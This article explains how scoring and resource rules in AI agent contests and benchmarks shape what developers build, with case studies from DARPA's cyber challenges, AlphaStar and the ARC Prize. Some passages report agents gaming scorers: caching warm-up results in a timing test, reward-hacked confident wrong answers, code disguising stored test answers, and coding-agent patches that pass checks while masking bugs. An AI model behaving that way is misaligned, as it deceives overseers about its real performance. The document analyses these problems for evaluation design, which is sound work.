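# How competition rules for AI agents shape which capabilities and behaviors get built

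## How contest rules steer what gets built

AI developers compare their systems in contests with a prize and a closing date, and on standing sets of tasks that anyone can run at any time, with the results on a public ranking. Many of these now test *agents*, AI systems that take a series of actions with tools to finish a task, such as repairing a program or answering a question from the web. Every such test has rules on who may enter, what they may use, what they must show and what earns points. Developers build toward those rules, so the rules affect which abilities and habits later agents have, though not always as the organizers intended.

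*Competition platforms* (Ustyuzhanin and Carlens, 2024) gives the usual definitions. A *contest* is an event with organizers, rules and participants who can win an award or a prize. A *benchmark* is an ongoing evaluation of methods or models under well-defined conditions, which allows standardized comparison. The *evaluation protocol* is the complete procedure behind a result. It includes the choice of test items, the format of the prompts, and how testers query the model and score its output, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

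The list has to be longer for agents, because they can open files, call tools and react to feedback. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the protocol as *P* = {*E*, *I*, *S*, *V*}, where *E* is the environment, *I* is the information that flows through it, *S* is the scoring function that assigns credit, and *V* is the verification mechanism. *V* supplies evidence that the agent earned the credit through the ability under test.

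Lessons carry over between contests, benchmarks and evaluation protocols because in each case somebody sets a task and a way of scoring it, and somebody with a stake in the result prepares for it. A company that runs its new model on a public benchmark and publishes the score in its announcement is an *entrant* (any team, program or model that competes), even though it never registered and cannot win a prize. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes a benchmark that its designers framed as a competition on fixed hardware. Each participant works to get the best out of its own method, which gives the others a strong baseline.

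Competitions differ from benchmarks mainly in how long they last. According to *Towards impactful challenges* (2023), competitions usually run for a limited period in several phases, while benchmarks have a single phase and often never end. Entrants can spend years fitting their systems to a benchmark that never ends. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026), which concerns machine learning for molecules and materials, recommends complementing benchmarks with one-time blind challenges. In these challenges, the test set cannot be in anyone's training data, and the reference answer often does not exist until the predictions have been submitted. Such challenges are expensive, especially when they require new laboratory measurements.

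### The rules an organizer has to write

The decisions come up in roughly this order:

1. **Points.** What raises the score, and how the *scorer* (the code, people or models that turn an entrant's output into points) adds up results across tasks. Escalante, Guyon and colleagues (2024), in *Challenge design roadmap*, advise a single objective metric for a single main question.
2. **Resources.** How much computing power, time and outside information an entrant may use. If entrants submit code instead of answers, the organizers can run it themselves and cap what it consumes.
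3. **Entries.** How many versions a team may submit, and how much it learns from each attempt.
4. **Coordination.** Whether entrants may help one another, and whether they may agree on private signals.
5. **Disclosure.** What entrants must reveal about their methods, to whom and when.
6. **Evidence.** What has to accompany an answer so that others can confirm it.
7. **Conduct.** Which ways of reaching a correct answer forfeit the points for it.
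8. **Auditing.** Who examines the records and the scorer, and what happens when they find something.

A *restriction* is any rule that limits what an entrant may use, do, know or withhold. The scorer applies the points rule on every run, but a restriction on conduct can be enforced only if somebody notices a breach. The platform also limits organizers' choice of rules. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens count 317 of 367 sizeable contests in 2023 on third-party platforms, and a platform that cannot run submitted code narrows the rules organizers can set on resources.

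### Four routes from a rule to a behavior

Developers choose projects that will score well. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) relays reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for top results on tests such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. To find the benchmarks that matter most to developers, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) takes the headline tables from five companies' release reports and keeps the benchmarks that at least two of the companies cite. This overlap is good evidence of where companies want to look strong, but weaker evidence that a benchmark prompted any project, since a company may have wanted the ability anyway. Organizers who decide to automate scoring also tend to drift toward testing abilities that a machine can easily score.

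Selection can fit an agent to a contest's rules even if nobody reads them. If a team tries many versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest score, that version will fit the test, whatever else it does. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) examines programs that automate this search by revising the software around a model. One of them, GEPA, made strong gains on a first set of tasks, but the gains carried over weakly or even negatively once the experimenters added a second set. Luck alone can also produce a winner. Suppose a team tries 100 versions, each with an independent 60% chance of solving any one of 100 tasks. The scores will average about 60 with a standard deviation of about 5, and the best version will typically score about 72 although it is no better than the rest.

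Training against a scorer fits the model itself to that scorer. Many developers train language models against a reward model, a second model that predicts what human raters will approve. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the familiar result, in which the model gives long, confident answers that the reward model rates highly but that are factually wrong. Models can also overfit when the scorer uses exact rules. On IFBench, a benchmark that *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* cites as a precedent, models trained on a small set of machine-checkable instructions overfitted to them and followed new ones poorly. Testing on fresh tasks is a decent defense against candidates that scored well by luck. It does less against a habit that the scorer rewards, because the same scorer will reward that habit on the new tasks too.

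Finally, an agent can discover a way to raise its score on its own during a test. Shao and colleagues argue that the effective task includes every available action that can improve the score, which is why agents that cheat on benchmarks often do so with ordinary steps. In one case they constructed, a timing test used the same inputs for the warm-up and the timed run. The agent stored its results during the warm-up, then looked them up during the timed run. Programmers routinely store results for reuse, so a general rule against cheating would not have settled whether this was allowed.

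### Three senses of "legible"

Organizers often want to understand how an entrant got a high score, not just see the score. An entry is *legible* if outsiders can understand it in at least one of three ways. It is *checkable* if the result comes with evidence that others can verify without trusting the entrant. It is *inspectable* if others can examine the method, such as the code or the conventions that partners agreed on. It is *readable* if a person can follow from the record what the agent did and why. For an agent, that record is usually the *trace*, the step-by-step log of its messages, tool calls and their results.

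A program that factors large numbers returns two factors, and anyone can check them by multiplying. The answer is just as certain if the owner keeps the code secret and the run leaves no log.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, until last month the most famous open problem in mathematics, is a harder case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the files, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem was the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. Anyone can inspect the files.

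AI-written proofs can be hard to read. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no paper in ordinary mathematical language, so other people have had to start writing one. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. Its November 22 draft reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright.

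It also matters exactly what a machine has checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before a reader can rely on it, including a check that the formal statement means what its author says. Checking the formal proof also does not verify the accompanying prose. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written argument. A contest that asks for both a *certificate* (a file that lets a simple program confirm the answer) and an explanation may therefore receive two different arguments, only one of them verified.

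### Opaque strategies

An *opaque strategy* is a way of competing that works better when others don't understand it, or that others can't understand from what the entrant shows. An entrant might end up with one for any of three quite different reasons.

Contests can encourage teams to keep secrets from their rivals. In the Trading Agent Competition, a yearly event in which programs buy and sell in simulated markets, a team that published its strategy beforehand would have revealed it to its opponents. *Competitive Benchmarking* (Ketter and Symeonidis, 2012) describes how the organizers instead encouraged teams to release their code after each round. Other teams could then run experiments against the strongest agents and build on them for the next year.

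Entrants may also try to deceive the scorer to earn points without doing the task. For example, a program might recognize the test questions and return stored answers, using plausible-looking code to hide this. Publication after the event comes too late to protect the ranking, so the organizer needs to audit entries before announcing the winner.

Some methods are hard to understand because nobody tried to make them clear. Alpöge wrote that he did not expect to produce anything readable and guessed that most of the proof's length was unnecessary; within a week, Rubinstein's page listed a shortened version. Machine-learning contests have a milder form of this problem. Escalante and colleagues quote the researcher Frank Hutter, who says that teams change their data preparation, training and tuning at the same time, so it is often unclear why one entry beats another. Hutter would split such contests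 into separate ones for each component. No one in these cases is hiding anything, so threatening disqualification would be the wrong remedy. Paying for clarity or asking a narrower question is more likely to work.

From outside, all of these can look the same: a high score with a thin record.

### Two agents under three rule sets

Which agent wins a contest can depend entirely on whether the rules reward record-keeping. In an invented example, agents X and Y attempt the same 100 tasks. X solves 65 but leaves no usable record, while Y solves 60 and leaves a full record of each.

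| Rule set | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per solved task | 65 | 60 | X |
| One point per solved task, only with a usable record | 0 | 60 | Y |
| One point per solved task, plus 0.1 for a usable record | 65 | 66 | Y |

In the last row, the result depends on the size of the bonus. With a bonus of *b* per record, Y wins when 60(1 + *b*) > 65, or when *b* is greater than 1/12 (about 0.083). With a bonus of 0.05, Y would have 63 points and lose.

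The builder's next decision about X matters more than the ranking. Suppose that the effort of keeping records would make X solve fewer tasks. Under the first rule set, records aren't worth losing even one task. With the bonus of 0.1, they are worth losing up to five of X's 65 solved tasks, since 60 × 1.1 is 66 but 59 × 1.1 is only 64.9. Under the second rule set, they are worth losing almost any number. But both rules that reward records reward whatever the reviewers accept as one, including a tidy account that the agent made up afterwards.

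Scoring rules can change how models rank. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that admits when it is unsure with a similar model that always guesses. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with probability *p* of being correct earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so the guesser ranks higher. How a benchmark combines task scores can matter as much as how it grades each task. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines SWE-fficiency, a benchmark for making programs run faster, and finds that a few tasks with low speedups can account for most of the score weight. A lead on this benchmark may therefore come from broad skill or from avoiding a few bad failures.

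### What kind of evidence exists

Most of the evidence on contest rules consists of case histories, mostly written by organizers. A typical account, by Ketter and Symeonidis, covers a decade of trading contests with more than 350 entries and mentions a design flaw in the purchasing side of one game that the organizers found and fixed. Symeonidis was general chair of the 2012 event. Organizers know details that nobody else does, but they are judging their own work, and in this case they had no second contest that kept the flaw for comparison. *Towards impactful challenges* urges organizers to ask afterwards whether participants solved the intended problem and whether the metric was appropriate. Those are the right questions, but the people who answer them usually chose the metric themselves.

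The record is thinner still for AI evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute about a 2026 draft guide, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge." Even with better reporting, a jump in scores after a new rule may have nothing to do with the rule, because the entrants, the prizes and the AI models that everyone builds on also change between rounds of a contest.

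A claim that a rule caused some behavior is therefore only as good as the comparison behind it, and there are four grades:

- **Randomized.** Researchers assign entrants to different rules by lot, so that only chance and the rules separate the groups. This is the best evidence and it is rare; an experiment on when contestants must disclose their solutions is one of the few examples.
- **Controlled.** Researchers keep the task fixed and change one condition. Shao and colleagues subtract the score an agent gets without a shortcut from the score it gets with one, and find differences of 0.447 to 1.00 in five cases. They could do this only where a sound comparison score existed, so the figures show how badly a shortcut can inflate a score, and leave open how much it usually does. Nor do such tests reveal what developers will choose to build next year.
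- **Case history.** Somebody describes what happened under a rule, or before and after a change, with nothing held fixed. This can establish that an outcome is possible and, if the records are detailed, how it came about. It cannot say how often to expect it.
- **Argument.** Somebody works out which behavior a rule pays for, as in the sums for X and Y or the comparison of the guessing model with the honest one. The mathematics can be beyond dispute and still leave open whether any entrant responds to the incentive.

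## Choosing what earns points and testing the score before launch

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has held two large contests for programs that find and repair security flaws without human help: the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014 to 2016) and the AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025). Organizers and entrants have written about the scoring of both, so readers can compare what the organizers hoped to encourage with what the teams did.

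### Writing the formula

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, each entrant received compiled programs containing flaws that the organizers had planted. For each program it could return a repaired replacement and a *proof of vulnerability*, an attack that makes a flawed program crash or leak data. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they and their fellow organizers decided what to measure. Security was the obvious choice, but a program that does nothing at all is perfectly secure. So they also measured whether the replacement still worked and how much it slowed down or grew. And because they wanted systems that could find flaws as well as block attacks, they added a reward for proofs. For each program, the result was:

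score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability runs from 0 to 1 and is the lower of two scores, one for the share of functional tests that the replacement passes and one for its use of processor time, memory and disk space. In the qualifier, overhead of up to 10% carried no penalty, and overhead of 100% reduced availability to zero. Evaluation runs from 1 to 2 and rises when the entrant's proofs succeed.

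The organizers multiplied the factors so that nobody could win by excelling at only one of them. Multiplication makes a factor essential only if that factor can fall to zero. An entrant that ignores a factor with a minimum of 1 keeps everything it has earned elsewhere, so that factor is only a bonus. The organizers deliberately made evaluation a bonus to avoid shutting out purely defensive systems. Security was a requirement in the qualifier and became a bonus in the final.

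In the qualifier, the organizers attacked every replacement with *reference proofs* from the people who had written the programs. A replacement that stopped none of them got a security score of 0. Otherwise it got 1, plus up to half a point for stopping the reference proofs and another half for stopping every attack from other entrants. Another reason for the organizers to rely on their own attacks was that anyone could register online. A team could have signed up under several false names, submitted attacks that only its main entry was built to stop, and raised that entry's security score.

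### Four strategies to try on a formula

Price and colleagues recommend trying a scoring formula on imaginary teams with simple strategies. They give the scores that four such teams would earn on a single program. The scores for the final assume one opponent that does nothing.

| Strategy | Qualifier | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced: repairs the program perfectly and proves the flaw | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |
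| Defense-only: repairs the program perfectly, no proof | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Offense-only: proves the flaw, no repair | 1 × 0 × 2 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Do-nothing: keeps the flawed program, no proof | 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

This kind of exercise led the organizers to require that a replacement stop at least one reference proof in the qualifier. But in the final column, doing nothing earns as many points as a perfect defense.

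The reason is that the organizers had dropped their reference proofs for the final, in which seven systems attacked each other over 96 rounds and could keep changing their replacement programs. The organizers expected the proofs to stop working on replacements after the first round, so they based the security score only on rivals' attacks. The score was 2 if no rival's attack succeeded in that round and 1 if any did. A flawed program that no rival broke therefore scored the same as a repaired one, and rivals broke only 20 of the 82 sets of programs. The organizers' reasoning was sound for replacements but did not apply to the original programs, which the reference proofs would still have broken. If the organizers had kept using the proofs against programs that entrants left untouched, doing nothing would have scored lower.

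### What doing nothing would have earned

DARPA released the score data for every round. According to a later recalculation from that data, an entrant that connected and then did nothing would have scored 258,500 points, enough for third place and its $750,000 prize. The winning system, Mayhem, scored 270,042 despite being offline for most of the second half of the contest, and the runner-up scored 262,036.

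The figure assumes that DARPA's round scores are correct and relies on a formula pieced together from several documents. It also treats an idle system as safe in any round when no attack on that program succeeded. Some attacks may have failed only because every rival had already installed a repair, and those attacks would have worked on the idle system.

Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, made the harsher assumption that once any team had lost a program to an attack, the idle system would lose the same program in every later round. The idle system would then score 255,678 points and still place third, only about 1,200 points ahead of Shellphish's own system, which actually finished third. Teams might also have held back attacks they expected to fail, but Shellphish doubts there were many, since the winner had repaired only ten programs.

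Repairing a program also lost a team points at first, because installing the replacement took the program out of service for one round and cut its availability to zero. Leaving aside points for attacks, a perfect repair lost 2 points immediately and saved 1 point in each later round in which a rival would have broken the program. If rivals break a program with probability *q* and then keep breaking it for *m* rounds, an early repair gains points on average when *q* × *m* is greater than 2. Rivals broke 20 of the 82 sets, so *q* was about 0.24 and attacks had to last more than eight rounds for an early repair to be worthwhile. Shellphish had expected *q* to be about 0.7, based on how many programs entrants had crashed in the qualifier. At that rate, three rounds would have been enough, so its system tried to repair everything.

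The team's system lost about 17,000 points to downtime, and it had to withdraw 17 of its 78 patches because they broke or slowed the program. In the team's simulations of other strategies, never patching would have placed second with 267,065 points, and patching a program only after first attacking it would have won with 271,506. These simulations assume that competitors would have behaved the same way, so the exact rankings mean little. The loss from downtime is more certain because it comes from rounds that were actually played.

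Idling would have earned far fewer points if the contest had been easier and the systems had found more flaws. But organizers rarely know in advance how good the entrants will be, so a formula should give sensible results for a weak field too. They can check this easily by running a *do-nothing baseline*, the score of an entrant that makes no attempt at the task, against the expected level of opposition. Measured from that baseline, the winner of the final gained 11,542 points, the runner-up gained 3,536, and the other five teams finished below zero. Subtracting the baseline from every total doesn't change the rankings, so organizers who want to change what teams build have to change how many points idling earns.

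### Side effects of the scoring

The organizers let teams put a network filter in front of their programs to block attacks. They expected teams to move heavy computation into the filter to avoid the processor-time penalty, so they also measured elapsed time. Most teams then avoided filters entirely, even for legitimate defense. According to Price and colleagues, some did so because they had no confidence that they could predict the penalty.

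Measuring elapsed time also gave one team a new way to hurt its opponents. Its attacks stole the data that earned points and then entered an infinite loop, which tied up the victim's processor and slowed its other programs. The organizers had already limited how many attacks a team could launch, to stop teams from flooding each other with traffic, but a single attack was enough to slow a victim this way. Nobody worked out how many points the victims lost as a result.

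Launching an attack carried no penalty, and a team could make up to ten attempts per round on each of a rival's programs. Some teams launched generic attacks whenever they had no working one. One system guessed randomly at secret data and was right once. At least twice, it replaced a working attack with a random guess that scored nothing.

The organizers wanted targeted repairs, so they penalized the extra memory and processor time that generic defenses use. But many of the programs were so small that a single extra page of memory could reduce availability to zero. To leave some slack, the organizers added an unneeded PDF file to each program, along with code that computed a checksum over it. Teams noticed that they could delete both, and used the freed resources for generic defenses. Many replacement programs used fewer resources than the originals. Price and colleagues conclude that resource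 penalties alone cannot force entrants to make targeted repairs on small programs.

Testing only the four simple strategies would have missed all of these tricks, because each one depends on how the system measures a factor, not on the overall formula. It also helps to ask what the easiest way to improve each measurement would be.

### Hidden and published metrics

Some of these problems came from secrecy. Partly to stop teams from gaming the metric, the organizers did not tell them plainly that it would count the processor cycles a program used. Instead, teams could practice against a test system and infer the effects on their scores. Price and colleagues regret this because some teams misunderstood the metric and optimized for their mistaken version of it. The penalty for resource use was meant to push teams toward targeted repairs, but it could do that only if they understood it.

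Teams could estimate overhead approximately. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* defines processor-time overhead as the replacement's total time over a set of tests, divided by the original's total, minus 1, and warns that the metrics at official events are more precise. But according to Team Shellphish, DARPA did not disclose before the final how overhead would turn into lost points. Teams knew that the first 5% of overhead in running time and in memory would lose them no points, but they could only guess the penalty beyond that. The practice sessions began unannounced and usually lasted about half an hour. Shellphish gave up on testing the performance of its patches during the final and relied on the feedback after installing them.

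Noise made the guessing harder. Shellphish compared the teams' availability scores in the first round of each program, when everyone was running the same unpatched copy. The averages should have been equal, but they ranged from 0.9824 to 0.9985, a gap of 1.6 percentage points, while third and fourth place were 1.1% apart. When the formula is hidden, a team whose score falls can't tell whether it was penalized or had a bad measurement.

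Hiding the scoring formula did not prevent the best-known exploit in this contest, since teams discovered the padding by probing. Secrecy did more to confuse teams that wanted to comply than to stop those looking for a trick. The argument for it, that entrants will exploit whatever they know, still has some force. This evidence comes from one contest, and there was no version with a published formula to compare it with. But organizers and entrants independently describe the same problem, and the mechanism is plausible.

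A reasonable compromise is to publish what counts and how it is scored, but hide the specific tests. DARPA did roughly this in its next contest. The *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) explains every part of the score but keeps the programs and the organizers' own attacks secret until the event. It also lets organizers disqualify a team that exploits the formula without fixing flaws. This works less well if entrants can train a model against the scorer many times, because training can find an exploit even if nobody has read the formula.

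### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge tested systems built around language models on real open-source software, into which the organizers had inserted realistic flaws. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyze the competition's records in *SoK*. The group includes organizers and members of three finalist teams, including the winner, so it is hardly neutral, but it had access to the complete database.

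Each challenge's score was the sum of four kinds of points, multiplied by an accuracy factor. A proof of vulnerability was worth 2 points and a patch 6. Correctly judging whether a code scanner's report described a real flaw was worth 1. A *bundle*, a claim that certain findings concern the same flaw, earned half the value of the proof and patch in it, plus up to 3 points for linking them to a scanner report. A perfect bundle was worth 7 points, and a wrong one lost as many points as it would have earned if correct. The designers based these values on how much of a software maintainer's time each submission would save or waste.

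The value of proofs, patches and assessments fell steadily the later they were submitted, reaching half at the deadline. A submission made with a fraction *f* of the time left kept 0.5 + *f*/2 of its full value.

This formula scores the four test strategies quite differently from the earlier one. A team that does nothing earns no points, because every point requires a submission. With immediate submissions, a proof alone earns 2 points, a patch alone earns 6, and both together, correctly bundled, earn 12. The organizers also brought back their own attacks. To count, a patch had to stop both the attacks they had written for a flaw and every attack any team had found for it.

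That last rule corrected a mistake in the semifinal, where a team could earn points for a patch only if it had its own proof of the flaw. This disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. Once the final removed the requirement, three of the seven teams had their systems patch suspected flaws the systems could not prove. The organizers also switched to the standard setup of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software, so teams no longer had to do separate engineering for each project. They also held three unscored rounds on a separate set of challenges, which let organizers and teams find faults before scoring began.

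Teams followed the incentives closely:

- Duplicate proofs did not count as errors, so all seven submitted each new proof as soon as they could.
- Duplicate patches did count as errors, so four teams calculated a minimal set of patches that covered every proof they had. Shellphish, back for this contest, also waited at least an hour in case a better set turned up.
- All three teams that patched unproven flaws delayed these patches. Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline.
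- Three teams called a scanner report correct only when they could match it to a proof, or in one case when a language model vouched for it, and never called one incorrect. They gave up the points for recognizing the five false reports.
- Bundles could lose points, so teams mostly linked findings that their systems had already connected while producing them. Of 99 bundles, 91 were right.

The patch points also rewarded some poor repairs. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the contest's 63 planted flaws to two coding agents. One of them, Claude Code, produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but experts found that 20 of those were wrong. The wrong patches typically stopped the crash but left its cause in place, for example by capping the number of steps in an endless loop. An organizer testing a scoring formula for repairs should therefore add a fifth strategy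 to the list, hiding symptoms without fixing the flaw.

### The accuracy multiplier and Theori's third place

The scoring guide defines the multiplier as 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of a team's counted submissions on a challenge that are accurate. This formula matches the reductions that Zhang and colleagues report. The reduction is 0.01% at 90% accuracy, about 6% at 50%, about 13% at 40%, and 41% at 20%.

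| Team | Accuracy of patches | Score before penalty | Penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 83.8% | 393.2 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 79.2% | 220.0 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 31.7% | 227.0 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 23.3% | 167.2 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 100% | 136.0 | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 75.0% | 105.3 | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 33.3% | 10.7 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

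Theori lost to Trail of Bits by 8.7 points but would have beaten it by 7 without the penalty. Most of Theori's errors came in bursts on a few challenges. The loss doesn't prove that guessing was a bad strategy for Theori, since its readiness to submit may also have earned some of its 227 points. Trail of Bits might also have submitted more under a milder rule.

The penalty also explains little of the overall ranking. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps to systems that crashed or stalled, including those of Theori and Trail of Bits. They estimate that a system that used ordinary techniques reliably would have reached the top three. They suggest that organizers enter their own baseline systems in future contests, which would also have been useful in 2016.

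### When a guess still pays

The multiplier penalizes a few mistakes only lightly. Suppose a team has immediately proved, patched and bundled one flaw, earning 12 points from three accurate submissions. It is considering a patch for a second flaw that it only suspects. If the patch works, it adds points and counts as accurate. If it fixes nothing, accuracy falls and the team loses some of the 12 points. The table gives the chance of success at which the expected gain equals the expected loss. A patch is worth 6 points at the start of the challenge and 3 at the deadline.

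| Wrong submissions so far | Multiplier | Break-even chance, 6-point patch | Break-even chance, 3-point patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.996 | 4.1% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 0.974 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 0.938 | 7.9% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 0.893 | 8.2% | 14.2% |

At full value, guesses that are right 10% of the time always raise a team's expected score, because the break-even chance never exceeds about 8.2%. At the deadline, they raise it for a team with at most one error so far, but not for a team with two. Guesses that are right 2% of the time raise the expected score only for a team with no errors yet, and at the deadline the expected gain is only 0.01 points.

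A team with no points on a challenge has nothing to lose by submitting many patches, because the formula never gives a score below zero. If the team submits ten patches and one works, the multiplier is 0.34 and it earns about 2.1 of the 6 points. With one working patch in fifty, it earns about 0.5. Brute force earns very little, but a team with spare computing power still has a reason to try it.

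Subtracting points for errors closes this gap. If a right answer earns *v* points and a wrong one loses *c*, a guess with probability *p* of being right gains points on average when *p* × *v* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*. For a 6-point patch, the deduction must exceed 0.67 points to deter guesses that are right 10% of the time, and 0.12 points for those right 2% of the time. The deduction has to rise with the guesser's accuracy, so organizers need to decide how sure an entrant should be before it submits an answer. Too high a deduction would also discourage the patches for unproven flaws that the final had just made possible. Deductions can outweigh the points an entrant earns, as they did for Fuzzing Brain, which finished with −1.1 points for its bundles on Java programs.

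Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case where *c* is zero, so any guess pays.

### Scoring the best attempt or every attempt

Some scores hide errors by counting only the best of an entrant's several attempts. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Humanity's First Exam*. They tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four variants. A peak score gives credit for a family if at least one of four attempts succeeds, and a consistency score gives credit only if all four do.

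The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try and had a peak score of 100%. Their consistency scores averaged 85.8%. Independent errors would explain much of this drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The lower scores therefore don't necessarily mean that the models have a weakness that doesn't show up in single tries.

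Consistency scoring distinguishes between models much better than peak scoring. Across 12 representative models, peak scores ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, while consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The peak score gives a developer whose model is already at 100% no reason to work on its occasional failures. Under the consistency score, raising single-try accuracy from 96% to 98% would lift the result from about 85% to 92%, if errors are independent. The peak score may still be the right one for a task with a reliable checker, such as searching for a proof, because a user can discard the failed attempts. A user can't do that when an agent sends payments.

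## Limiting computing power, speed and information

Even with a sound scoring formula, an entrant can win through an advantage the organizers never meant to test, such as superhuman reflexes or a bigger computer. Organizers can respond by capping resources or by limiting what an entrant sees and how fast it acts. Each limit also changes which engineering work is worth doing.

### AlphaStar's camera and speed limits

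In January 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed ten games of the strategy game StarCraft II in which its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, each by 5–0. The program averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than its opponents. Players objected that, despite this average, AlphaStar acted in short bursts far beyond human speed, steering units in several places at once. It also saw all visible parts of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera around.

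DeepMind had already set a loose limit on AlphaStar's speed. The program could take 50 actions in any five seconds, even if it took them all in a single second. A version with a camera view then lost its only public match, to one of the same professionals. That match is weak evidence about the camera's effect, because this version had trained for only a week and the professional won by exploiting a strategic weakness.

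In the version it published in October 2019, DeepMind kept the camera and allowed at most 22 actions in any five seconds. A professional player had approved these conditions. This version placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. The new limits largely addressed the complaint about unfair speed. It is unclear whether they also led to better strategy, because DeepMind changed the training at the same time.

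### A poor radio link for rescue robots

In its Robotics Challenge, DARPA degraded the radio link between robots and their remote human operators because it wanted the robots to do more for themselves. The robots did disaster work such as opening a door, turning a valve and cutting through a wall. In the 2013 trials, the connection switched between a better and a worse setting every minute. In the June 2015 finals, once a robot went indoors, its operators had a constant link of only 9,600 bits per second, and the fast link for images and scans cut out for up to 30 seconds at a time.

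Teams responded by dividing the work between operator and robot. Typically, the operator marked the valve in a three-dimensional scan and chose the next step, and the robot planned and made the movement. This took more autonomy than steering each joint remotely, but people still made the decisions. Operators could also wait for the next burst of images without directly losing points, because time counted only as a tiebreaker.

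Three teams tied by completing all eight tasks, and the South Korean team KAIST won because it took 44 minutes, six fewer than the runner-up. Its robot could kneel and roll on wheels, which made falls less likely but was unrelated to the radio rules. An organizer who wants autonomy should make the radio interruptions too long for an entrant to wait out and still be competitive.

### Open and equal hardware in computer chess

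The World Computer Chess Championship, first held in 1974, has let teams use any machine for most of its history, and some teams focused on hardware. Belle won in 1980 and Deep Thought in 1989 with custom chess circuits, and Cray Blitz won in 1983 and 1986 on a supercomputer. But Fritz won in 1995 on an ordinary PC, ahead of a prototype of IBM's Deep Blue.

In 2008 Rybka won the World Computer Chess Championship on a cluster of computers, a title it later lost in a dispute over originality. The organizers limited entrants to eight processor cores in 2009, but dropped the limit a year later and added a second event, the World Chess Software Championship, in which every program runs on the same type of machine. In 2013 Junior won the open event and HIARCS won on equal hardware. With so few games, luck may explain a single year's results, but holding two events at least separates the search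 for the strongest complete system from the search for the best program on a given machine.

Equal hardware became harder to define once some chess programs relied on neural networks, which run best on graphics processors. The Top Chess Engine Championship supplies both graphics processors and ordinary ones, but someone still has to decide how much of each kind makes a fair match.

### The ARC Prize's contest and leaderboard

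The ARC Prize is a yearly contest based on the ARC-AGI tests, which people find fairly easy. In ARC-AGI-2, an entrant sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, new in 2026, puts an agent into small video games without instructions. The 2026 rules bar internet access during scoring, which excludes the leading commercial models.

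ARC Prize contest entrants must run their systems on modest hardware. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes the ARC-AGI-2 limit as four L4 graphics processors and at most 12 hours for 240 hidden tasks. ARC-AGI-3 entrants get one graphics processor and nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). The organizers keep a separate leaderboard that accepts commercial models and shows each system's score next to its cost per task. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* puts the contest budget at $50 for 120 tasks, or about $0.42 per task.

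*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best contest entry in 2025 scored 24% at $0.20 per task. The winning team, NVARC, came from the chip maker NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA, long written reasoning and tool use could not fit into the time limit, so the team had large models produce practice puzzles beforehand and trained a small model on them to answer quickly. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach, with more than 2.3 million artificial puzzles and a model of only about 200 million parameters. Because the scored run was limited, teams did much of their computing in the months before it, when no rule restricted how much they used.

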